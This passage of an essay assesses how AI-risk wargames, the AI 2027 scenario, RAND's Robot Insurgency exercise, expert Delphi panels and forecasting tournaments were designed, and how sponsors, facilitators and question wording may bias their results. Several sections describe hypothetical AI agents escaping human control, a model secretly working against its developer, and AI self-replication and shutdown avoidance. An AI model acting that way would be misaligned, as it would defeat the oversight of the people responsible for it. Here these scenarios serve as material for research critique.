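Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected their impressions with some care. Alexander Saeri, the only one of the four who hadn't run any of the games, reminded each facilitator only of the sessions he had run. Each facilitator wrote down his lessons alone before all three sorted them together. This resembles the first round of a Delphi study, and it prevented one facilitator from setting the list for everyone.

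The questions were less neutral than the procedure. The first was which key insights about AI "need to be communicated to decision-makers and policymakers", which presupposes that such insights exist. The answer at the top of the list was that AI poses risks up to and including existential ones, and that governments must take them seriously. The paper supports this answer mainly with published research and hardly with anything that happened in a game. The facilitators may be right, but they would probably have given the same answer in 2019, so it is weak evidence of what they learned from the games.

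Clients paid for 22 of the 43 games. Most of the free games were for groups that arranged their own session, and five were at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. It is hard to guess how payment would influence a facilitator. An AI company might prefer a session in which companies behave well, while an insurer might get more value from one in which things go badly wrong. A vivid session is probably easier to sell than a dull one, whoever is paying. Comparing paid and free games would help, but they also had different kinds of players, and most of the games have no form to compare.

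### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

The exercises of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, reached the public mainly as a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might overtake human abilities within a few years, centring on a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The AI 2027 website elsewhere mentions "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of participants, which may be an older count.

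Project staff ran the exercises, and four of them wrote the scenario. They worked through it until they reached an ending, then threw that version away and started again. They say they weren't aiming at any particular ending. The first version they kept ends in disaster. They then wrote a second branch from roughly the same starting point to show a more hopeful outcome, and revised it several times.

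The writers openly wanted the hopeful ending. The disastrous one is harder to classify. People can reach the ending they expected without aiming for it, especially if they also chose the starting point and the people who came to the exercises. But the hopeful ending needed a separate effort, which suggests that the writers' assumptions led more easily to the disastrous one. This doesn't show how likely either ending is. Readers who see the two side by side may think they are equally likely, though the hopeful one exists because the writers decided that there should be a second ending.

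It is also unclear how much the exercises contributed. A scenario "informed by" 25 sessions might have taken its whole plot from them or only a couple of ideas. A reader can't tell whether the sessions usually ended in disaster, or whether the writers left out any endings they found implausible. The published scenario could look the same even if the players had avoided catastrophe in 20 of the 25 sessions.

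The date in the title of *AI 2027* shows a milder version of the push seen in Intelligence Rising. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for the events they describe, while the writers' medians ran from 2028 to 2035. Both can be true. If the chance of some breakthrough is 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the halfway point doesn't come until 2030, and there is an 80% chance that the breakthrough doesn't happen in 2027. A story has to pick a year, and the most likely one is a defensible choice, though it is also the earliest and most frightening of the defensible choices. The writers first put this explanation in a footnote and later moved it to the foreword to make it clearer.

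The writers have some claim to be taken seriously as forecasters. Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021 that anticipated the rise of chatbots, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Lifland ranks first on the leaderboard of a forecasting competition run by RAND. Most participants in AI exercises have weaker credentials, though forecasting competitions reward accuracy on questions whose answers can be checked, which is far from true of the endings of *AI 2027*.

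The AI Futures Project has since changed one of the assumptions in *AI 2027*, which was that one company would dominate the American race. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) noted that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and in the new scenario OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model is working against it and shuts it down. A company with a comfortable lead could do that and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would probably lose it. Players of Intelligence Rising resisted a future dominated by a single company, and their preference was closer to how things looked in early 2026 than the original assumption was.

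### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is a more conventional record of exercises. It describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario in a series about the "day after" a crisis involving very advanced AI. Ten to sixteen people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting, and dedicated notetakers write down what the players say.

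RAND wrote both turns of the game in advance. In the first, a massive cyberattack has hit the country and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, about a week later, the officials learn that the attackers are AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading through the world's computer systems. Because the turns were fixed, no adjudicator had to decide whether the players' plans worked. This removed one way of steering the result, but the players never found out whether their decisions in the first turn were good.

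Players' preferred responses differed sharply depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They concluded that the government needed the ability to identify an attacker quickly, better tools for analysing AI, tougher infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance.

The first of these conclusions follows almost directly from a scenario in which the attacker's identity is unknown. The others match RAND's research questions about what issues the players were trying to understand, what capabilities they wished they had and what playbooks needed to be written. A group asked what it wishes it had will usually name something. RAND had also decided beforehand that American policy on advanced AI would probably develop through crises, and that the government was unlikely to manage the problem mainly by making policy in advance. That is a reasonable guess, but players placed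 in a crisis meeting had no opportunity to question it.

The useful part of the record is its detail about which tools were missing and why, since a sponsor could have written a call for preparedness without the players' input. Players pointed out, for example, that most of the people able to analyse a rogue AI work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of infected networks for information.

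Repeating the scenario with different players was sensible because it shows which ideas recur. But four runs isn't many. If only half of all possible groups would have asked for a response plan, there would still be about a one in sixteen chance that all four did. The scenario, research team and questions also stayed the same, so any effect they had on the results would have appeared in every run. RAND plans to look for trends once it has enough runs.

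The donors who helped pay for the work included Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have funded efforts to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings, and nothing in the report suggests otherwise. But the subject was chosen before there were any findings. A centre that studies the national security effects of very advanced AI, with money from people who worry about it, was always more likely to simulate a robot insurgency than a decade in which AI falls short of expectations.

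### Exercises for governments

Organisers can influence players by briefing them before a game. In 2025, two staff members of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Washington think tank, ran an AI crisis simulation alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. They presented the institute's own research before play began, according to its short article *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Briefings are normal, and players who know nothing about a subject make poor decisions. But if the players then raised the concerns in the briefing, nobody could tell whether they would have thought of them on their own.

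American intelligence agencies use games for a narrower purpose. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes war games that a CIA directorate designed with IQT, a firm that finds new technology for the agency. Intelligence officers try out AI assistants in imagined future work and report what helps. The games run on Snow Globe, the language-model software that Hogan and Brennen used for their doves and hawks. The organisers chose games because trial and error in real intelligence work could be too risky.

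This is a good way to find out which tools officers like, but it isn't designed to find out whether the agency should rely on such tools at all. An officer who thought it shouldn't would have to say so when answering a different question. The exercise is also more typical of what governments publish because its subject is far from catastrophic. Officials who simulate a disastrous AI attack have good reasons to keep the results to themselves, including not giving attackers ideas, so the public record of these exercises is probably incomplete.

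### Companies rehearsing a backlash

The companies' exercises about a public revolt are the least documented, with only a single news report based largely on unnamed insiders. Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many insiders thought it would come within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios and said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

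These exercises are gloomy about AI. The industry imagines its own products shutting off the water, which it would not do if it wanted only reassurance. If any part is comfortable for the companies, it is what they do next. Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and that executives want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe.

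The planners' political assumptions also suit them. They assume that Democrats will move fast to shut down AI and then run into difficulties: members of Congress who don't understand the technology, an economy that depends on building AI infrastructure, and freely downloadable models that no law can recall. Each of these is a reason a shutdown wouldn't work. All three may be correct, and the third is hard to dispute. But union leaders or relatives of people harmed in the attack would probably have produced a different list, perhaps starting with what the companies could have done to prevent it.

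Nobody outside the companies can check how much the exercises influenced this strategy. Executives may have already decided to lobby Congress and used the exercises to rehearse. Some of the insiders who spoke to Curi may have wanted to seem better prepared or more worried than their colleagues.

| Exercise | Who chose the question | Who played | Who ran play and ruled on outcomes | What the public can read |
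|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Its designers | Groups recruited by word of mouth; effective altruism conference-goers | The designers, with dice | A paper by the designers, with forms behind 17 of 43 games |
| AI Futures Project | Project staff | Hundreds of people | Project staff | *AI 2027* and its two endings |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | RAND researchers | People chosen for their careers and knowledge | A RAND facilitator; the events were fixed in advance | A report on four runs |
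| Institute for Security and Technology | Its staff | People at a Washington symposium | Its staff | A short article |
| CIA and IQT | The two organisations | Intelligence officers | The organisers, using Snow Globe | An article in a CIA journal |
| AI company exercises | The companies | Company teams and executives | Undisclosed | Press reports and a statement from OpenAI |

### What nobody has tried

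In every exercise in the table, the organisation that chose the question also ran the play or controlled it. None of the exercises had a control group. To find out whether Intelligence Rising makes people more worried about AI, its organisers could ask players for their estimates of AI risk before and after a game, and put the same questions to similar people who spent the afternoon reading about AI instead. Randomly assigning some groups to a version with slower AI progress would show how much of the effect came from the pace the designers chose. Even the evaluation by Mani and colleagues might not include these comparisons, since asking players what they learned is much easier.

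No team has run a rival team's scenario. RAND could give Robot Insurgency to a facilitator who thinks rogue AI is far-fetched, and the AI Futures Project could let sceptics invite the players and rule on the outcomes of its exercises. If the sceptics' sessions also ended in disaster, that would be far more persuasive than a twenty-sixth session run by the original team. Because HvA's game changed the rules, roles and players all at once, its results can't be compared with those of Intelligence Rising and don't fill this gap.

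Advocates of these exercises have mostly had other priorities. *Rehearsing the Future*, an essay recommending tabletop exercises on AI risk, praises them for training people's judgement under pressure and for bringing a military tool into classrooms and charities. It starts from the premise that "we are not yet prepared" for the century's coordination problems. That premise suits training, but an exercise meant to find out how prepared people are would have to leave the question open.

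Keeping full records would be the easiest improvement. Millennium Challenge 2002 became the best-documented case of a scripted wargame because an angry participant and the command that ran it both wrote down which rulings changed the result. Intelligence Rising has a form with a space for changes made to the game before or during play, but 26 of its games have no form. If facilitators noted each important ruling, the chance of success they gave it and the die roll, outsiders could check whether the endings followed from what the players did or from what the facilitators expected.

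## What expert panels on AI risk have shown

Expert panels leave better records than games because panellists answer written questions with numbers. Readers can often work out how much of a result came from the wording of the questions, the choice of panellists or the arithmetic. For a few panels, events have already shown who was right.

### The study of 272 experts

The Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026 looked ahead to late 2030. Between September and November 2025, panellists spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of the 24 risks. The points they put on the top level gave their chance of a catastrophe. They did this for a "business as usual" future, in which governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and for a "pragmatic mitigations" future, in which they make cost-effective efforts to address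 them.

Under business as usual, the highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm. Weapons and cyberattacks averaged 21.0%, concentration of power 18.0%, and competition between AI developers or states 16.6%. With mitigations, the first two fell to 12% and competition fell to 7%, but five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

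If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by late 2030, and the other six at least 5%, then on average at least two of the 24 should reach it. The chance that at least one does depends on how the risks are correlated. It would be about 89% if they were independent, but could be as low as 21.5% if they tended to occur together. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they never asked for that probability and think catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

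### Who was on the panel

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database and other experts' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other panellists, apparently about 109, came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. People who nominate themselves for a study of AI risk probably think AI risk matters, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than experts in general.

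A modest difference between the two groups would be enough to change the headline result. If the invited experts averaged 8.5% on some risk and the other 109 averaged 13%, the panel's average would be 10.3%. That would put the risk among the 18, although the invited experts' average alone would not. The paper doesn't compare the two groups' answers.

Drop-out probably mattered less. Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. Even if those who stayed gave a risk an average probability of 15% and the 58 who left gave it 5%, the average for all 272 would be 12.9%.

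The panellists rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise. Saeri and colleagues concede that people may be especially worried about their own field. However, the average panellist claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, so many of them were not narrow specialists. The number of panellists per risk ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations.

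One question avoided this problem by asking every panellist to pick three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and concentration of power second, so the high severity ratings for these risks weren't just the specialists' view. But overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth in severity.

About two thirds of the panellists who named an employer worked for universities or other research organisations. Only nine panellists said they worked for a leading AI company, which is too few to show whether a commercial interest lowers people's estimates.

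Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the paper by Saeri and colleagues has 188 authors, five of whom formed the core team. Many of the others were panellists who also reviewed and edited the paper, which gave the panel a way to object if the core team misrepresented its views. The promise of authorship may also have kept panellists from dropping out, if they knew about it in time. But making panellists authors leaves fewer independent experts to criticise the result. Saeri and colleagues reply that they collected the answers anonymously and that nobody with a competing interest worked on the design or analysis.

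Two contributing authors list the sponsor, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, as their employer. Even if both were panellists, they could hardly have moved the average of the 80 people who rated concentration of power. The bank's review of the design could have mattered more, since the design determined what counted as a catastrophe, but it's hard to guess which answer the bank would have wanted.

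### What counted as a catastrophe

A risk was rated catastrophic, the top level, if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global loss of privacy. The financial threshold is much the easiest to reach. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good for most people.

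Other panellists thought the catastrophe had already happened, commenting that scams and cyberattacks cost the world more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Someone who reasons this way should put the chance of catastrophe near 100%. If one panellist in ten said 90% and the rest said 5%, the average would be 13.5%.

Saeri and colleagues made one change that lowered the figures. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after testing the questionnaire on six experts, because some risks already cost more than that a year. The level below catastrophic stops at $10 billion, so the change left a gap in the scale. A panellist who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down, and one asked which to do. Saeri and colleagues accept that the scale is imprecise and say that a single scale for 24 kinds of risk was bound to be.

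The scale also doesn't separate harm that AI adds from harm that would have happened anyway. Slattery (2026) announced the study on an internet forum in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, AI may have become associated with risks that it hasn't increased. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack were 15% without AI and 21% with it. AI would have added six percentage points, but a panellist could reasonably answer 21%.

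A panellist had raised the same problem with a medical example. A common formula for estimating kidney function is less accurate for some groups of patients, so some of them die waiting for a transplant. The most likely alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance might not cover. The panellist asked whether to count all those deaths or only the ones that this alternative would have prevented.

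Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations vague. They worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would anchor people to a number whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. They admit that different panellists may therefore have imagined different policies.

Pairing the two futures is also a problem because anyone who rates the same risk with and without mitigations can see that the second figure should be lower. The average severity of all 24 risks did fall, but the direction of that change is almost no evidence that mitigations work. Its size is slightly stronger evidence, though one panellist wondered how much bias lay behind a round shift of five or ten percentage points.

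Some features of the study may have made the figures too low. The panellists answered in late 2025, before another year of fast AI progress, and the scale left out harm to animals and AI systems. But the definition of catastrophe probably pushed the figures up more than anything else, because it included ordinary economic losses.

### Between the rounds

The paper gives no figures for how far the severity answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell from it whether the panel converged. The data are public, so someone could work it out.

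Several details suggest that the pull toward the group was weaker than in the laboratory experiments on Delphi panels. Panellists saw the spread of answers and other people's reasons, not just an average. They seem to have received feedback on severity only once, before the third round. The questionnaire also came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

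A language model wrote summaries of the panellists' reasons, with the full comments below. One summary, on AI that pursues its own goals, began with "concerned experts" and ended with those who thought the risk implausible. A panellist quoted its account of the doubters and argued against it. The summary looks fair, but its order and wording were the model's, and at least one person was responding to that version of the debate, which makes the model a kind of facilitator.

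Saeri and colleagues claimed consensus only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, and they gave two definitions of consensus. In the methods section, consensus requires 90% of ratings within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. In the supplement, the second figure is more than 50%. This may be a slip, but readers need to know which definition was used to check which results count as consensus.

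### From footnote to headline

A footnote in the paper describes the probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. A heading on the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states more boldly that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The sentence below it attributes the judgement to experts, but many people will read only the heading. Slattery put it more carefully to Burnham: "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

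A press release from MIT Sloan, the university's business school, says that catastrophic AI risks are far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. The paper supports a similar claim with guidelines that two American agencies use for dam safety. A burst dam drowns people, whereas the catastrophes in the Delphi study include a million engineers losing a year's pay. Almost anyone would find a 10% chance of a deadly dam failure intolerable, but whether a 10% chance of that loss of pay is intolerable depends on what else happens to the economy.

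### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In footnotes, Saeri and colleagues compare their figures with those of forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. The main source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were split fairly evenly between experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

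The participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the experts put the chance of extinction at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%.

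Months of argument hardly changed either group's views. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, people drifted toward whatever figure the experimenter showed them. The tournament's participants knew more and had thought about the subject for longer. They also had like-minded people around them, which made it easier to hold out than it is for a single outlier in a Delphi study. Panels of committed experts may be less prone to herding than the experiments suggest, and more affected by whatever determined who joined.

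The organisers looked for experts partly through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with about 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore reflect where the experts came from as well as what they knew. People who believe that AI could end humanity have a reason to become experts on it, so some of the experts' worry probably came before their expertise and some came from it.

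### How much of the gap is wording

The Delphi's 10% threshold is about 29 times the tournament experts' estimate of 0.35% and 1,000 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. But the tournament counted only disasters that kill at least about 800 million people, while the Delphi required at least a million deaths or a large enough loss of another kind.

The difference in the death toll alone could close much of this gap. Suppose a disaster that kills a hundred times as many people is ten times less likely. A disaster that kills a million people would then be about 28 times likelier than one that kills 800 million. That would raise 0.35% to 9.9%, almost exactly the Delphi's line, but would raise the superforecasters' 0.01% to only 0.28%.

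This calculation depends heavily on its assumption. If a hundredfold increase in deaths made a disaster only about three times less likely, the experts' figure would rise to just 1.9%. The other routes to catastrophe would still add something. They could add a great deal for losses above $100 billion, which some panellists thought had already happened.

Some of the remaining difference arises because the Delphi figures are means and the tournament figures are medians. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. If the Delphi answers had the same ratio of mean to median, a mean of 10% would correspond to a median of about 3.5%.

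Differences in wording and averaging could plausibly explain the whole gap between the Delphi panel and the tournament's experts. They probably can't explain all of the gap between the panel and the superforecasters, who disagreed with the tournament's experts even on identical questions.

Saeri and colleagues also argue that their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, an estimate of 10% agrees with anything from 1% to 100%. The platform question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is a much lower threshold for deaths than theirs and a higher one for money.

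### An attempt to settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

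The organisers asked both sides to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the sides by only about one percentage point out of roughly twenty. Neither side changed its view much during the project.

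The two sides came much closer when the question was broader. The concerned group put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through a major fall in population or wellbeing, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be. An organiser could accurately report a deep split by choosing the first question, or agreement between experts and superforecasters by choosing the broader one.

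These participants had volunteered to spend weeks with people they disagreed with, so they were probably more open to persuasion than most. That makes the lack of change in their views more striking, but the group had only 22 people.

### Who answers surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers are a useful comparison because their organisers invite everyone who meets a publication rule, whether or not they care about risk. Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and about 15% replied. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

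A low response rate makes it hard to tell how common a view is among the researchers invited. For the lower figure, the share of everyone invited who held that view could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of those who didn't respond held it, to about 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

Grace and colleagues tried to limit self-selection by saying little about the subject in their invitations, which mentioned the future of AI progress but not extinction. That probably helped, because researchers worried about extinction had no special reason to open the message. But the people who replied may still not have been typical, since researchers who expect AI to change the world may be keener to talk about its future.

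The evidence of self-selection is therefore mostly indirect. The tournament's experts had much closer ties to effective altruism than its superforecasters did, and the Delphi team suspects that volunteers worry more. But the surveys of AI researchers, which rely less on people who seek out the subject, still found a lot of concern. Self-selection probably raises the figures but doesn't explain all of the concern.

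| Panel | What the participants judged | By when | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 34 to 163 experts per risk | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar harm, from one kind of risk | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks (means) |
| 2022 tournament, experts | AI kills a tenth of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% (median) |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | The same | 2030 | 0.01% (median) |
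| Adversarial collaboration, concerned group | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Adversarial collaboration, sceptics | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | Within 100 years | 5% (median), 14.4% (mean) |

### Repeated panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of one panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. Readers can therefore compare the answers of people with different interests, which they can't do with the Delphi and its nine employees of leading AI companies.

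The organisers of an expert panel choose its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that the organisers designed the fourth survey around the idea that AI could speed up its own development and set off an explosion in capabilities. That is a sensible subject, but a panellist who answers a whole questionnaire about it may come away thinking such an explosion is more likely.

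They also write the summaries. In February 2026 the Institute reported on a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views and that the full report was more nuanced than the Institute's blog post. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to dislike the idea that AI will soon replace them. Its complaint is still easy to believe, because a summary of the Delphi study also dropped the nuance.

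The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat of a question, which the panel originally answered in summer 2025. Repeating questions lets the Institute see how opinions change as events unfold. Herding is a less likely explanation for revisions made after a year of news than for revisions made a few weeks after seeing the group's answers, though panellists read one another's work and the same headlines.

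### Too comfortable or too alarmed

Only the 2022 tournament has a sizeable set of forecasts whose outcomes are already known. By 2025 its organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups were too cautious in their AI forecasts.

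| Outcome | Chance the superforecasters gave it | Chance the experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because the same improvement in language models lies behind all of them. But the surprise was large, especially for the less worried group. The panel underestimated how fast AI would improve.

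A later check seems likely to point the same way. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

The tournament's other results don't support the conclusion that experts should raise all their estimates of AI risk. Both groups were far too hopeful about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. People may expect a lot from the technology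 they study.

Simple rules, such as predicting no change or extending the current trend, also beat individual forecasters. The organisers attribute this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. This is weak evidence that forecasters gave dramatic events too much weight, so the panel may have underestimated AI's abilities and slightly overestimated the risk of rare disasters.

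The organisers found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. The superforecasters' bigger mistakes on AI therefore don't show that they are wrong about extinction. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate on short-term questions.

None of these checks covers harm from AI on the scale that the panels worry about. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, when the Delphi's five-year period also ends. The Delphi will be harder to check because its definition of catastrophe includes outcomes such as a global collapse of democracy, and people will disagree about whether that has happened. Some panellists already think scams and cyberattacks have passed the threshold for catastrophe, and somebody will have to decide whether to count those as correct predictions.

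## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Most safeguards for AI risk exercises come from the experience of people who run wargames and panels, and hardly anyone has tested them in the exercises themselves. Researchers in medicine and psychology have tested some similar safeguards, because they run thousands of studies that are alike enough to compare. People who design AI risk exercises can use that evidence, but cautiously, because workshops differ from drug trials.

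### Before anyone plays

Downes-Martin advises a game's director to meet the sponsor in person for about an hour before designing anything. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why he wants it, why he doesn't already have it and when he is leaving his post. The staff member who will handle the game day to day also attends.

The director spends most of the hour asking the sponsor "Why do you want it?" and then asking why again about each answer. One sponsor wanted a game about sea bases, which let troops land without using another country's territory. He first said they were easier to protect than land bases, then that this was because ships can disperse, and finally that he wanted to keep his options open. A designer who heard only the first answer might have built a game about defending ships.

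Asking a sponsor why he doesn't already have what he wants tends to reveal office politics. An AI company that wants to rehearse shutting down a model might admit that its security and sales teams disagree about who can give the order. That disagreement may be a better subject for the exercise than the one the company proposed.

The director then writes a paper of one to three pages, which the sponsor corrects or signs. Anyone can later compare the report with what the sponsor said he wanted. The evidence for this safeguard is advice and the episode in which a sponsor contradicted his own staff. It takes little effort, but it can't stop a sponsor from signing slanted objectives. Millennium Challenge had a written analysis plan, and it did not allow for rejecting the concept. It would help to ask the sponsor a fifth question, "What result would make you drop this idea?"

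Downes-Martin also recommends funding a game from a budget that the sponsoring organisation doesn't control. This too is advice rather than evidence, though it fits Haffa and Patton's recollection that results favoured whichever service was the host. Finding another funder is difficult because foundations that fund work on AI risk also have opinions about it, so using their money would replace one funder's preferences with another's. A company can at least pay in full beforehand and agree not to hire the facilitator again for a year or two, which removes the facilitator's fear of not being paid and much of the hope of another contract.

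Writing predictions down beforehand has better evidence behind it. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because a new drug has more trouble beating good existing care than beating poor care.

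Before play, the sponsor, the designer and the players could each write a sealed forecast of the result, which takes about fifteen minutes. If the result matches only the designer's forecast, readers have a reason to look closely at the design. The forecasts need to stay sealed until play ends, or they become hints about what the organiser wants.

### Choosing people

Inviting people who are known to disagree works better than asking someone to pretend to disagree. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment in which about 200 employees and managers worked on a business case in groups of three. Groups whose members already agreed mostly asked for information that supported their choice. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

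Their experiment measured what information groups looked for, not whether they reached the right answer. Including dissenters also takes time, and some will refuse to be associated with a company's event. The choice of dissenters can introduce bias too, as it did when Team B's organisers recruited only people more pessimistic than the CIA. Organisers can avoid some of this bias by inviting sceptics from both sides and letting each side nominate its own.

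Reporting how many people declined takes little effort, but it doesn't show what they thought. The invitation could therefore include one question for everyone, including those who can't come. Suppose 40 of 200 invited experts join a panel and put some risk at 12% on average, while another 60 decline but answer the question, averaging 5%. Readers would then know that the panel was more worried on average than those 60, but not what the 100 who never replied thought. No one seems to have tried this on an AI panel.

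### During play

Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend that sponsors and other interested parties neither adjudicate nor play Blue, the home side. They would rather put these people on Red, where sponsors have to attack their own plans. They also want an independent board to review everything from the assumptions to the analysis.

The best evidence for outside adjudicators comes from medicine. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which patients were judged by two sets of assessors, one that knew who had received the treatment and one that didn't. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Adjudicating an imaginary cyberattack leaves more to opinion than most medical assessments, so the bias could well be larger in a game. But an adjudicator can't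 be blind to which team made a move, and someone who didn't design the game may misunderstand it. The designer can explain the rules, as long as the adjudicator makes the rulings.

Downes-Martin and colleagues also suggest that the sponsor approve the adjudication rules in writing. The sponsor could then bias the rules, but bias is easier to find in a written rule than in an improvised ruling.

When a senior person demands a change during play, Downes-Martin advises the director to explain the damage it would do, stop the game if necessary and consult the sponsor. If the director's superiors order the change anyway, the director should make it and record in the report who asked for it and what effect it had. The evidence for keeping such a record comes from past cases. People can judge which results of Millennium Challenge to ignore because Van Riper listed the rulings. A log might also discourage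 interference, since a general who knows that his name will appear in the report may decide not to intervene, but that is a guess. Keeping a log requires one note-taker and a sponsor who can tolerate some embarrassment.

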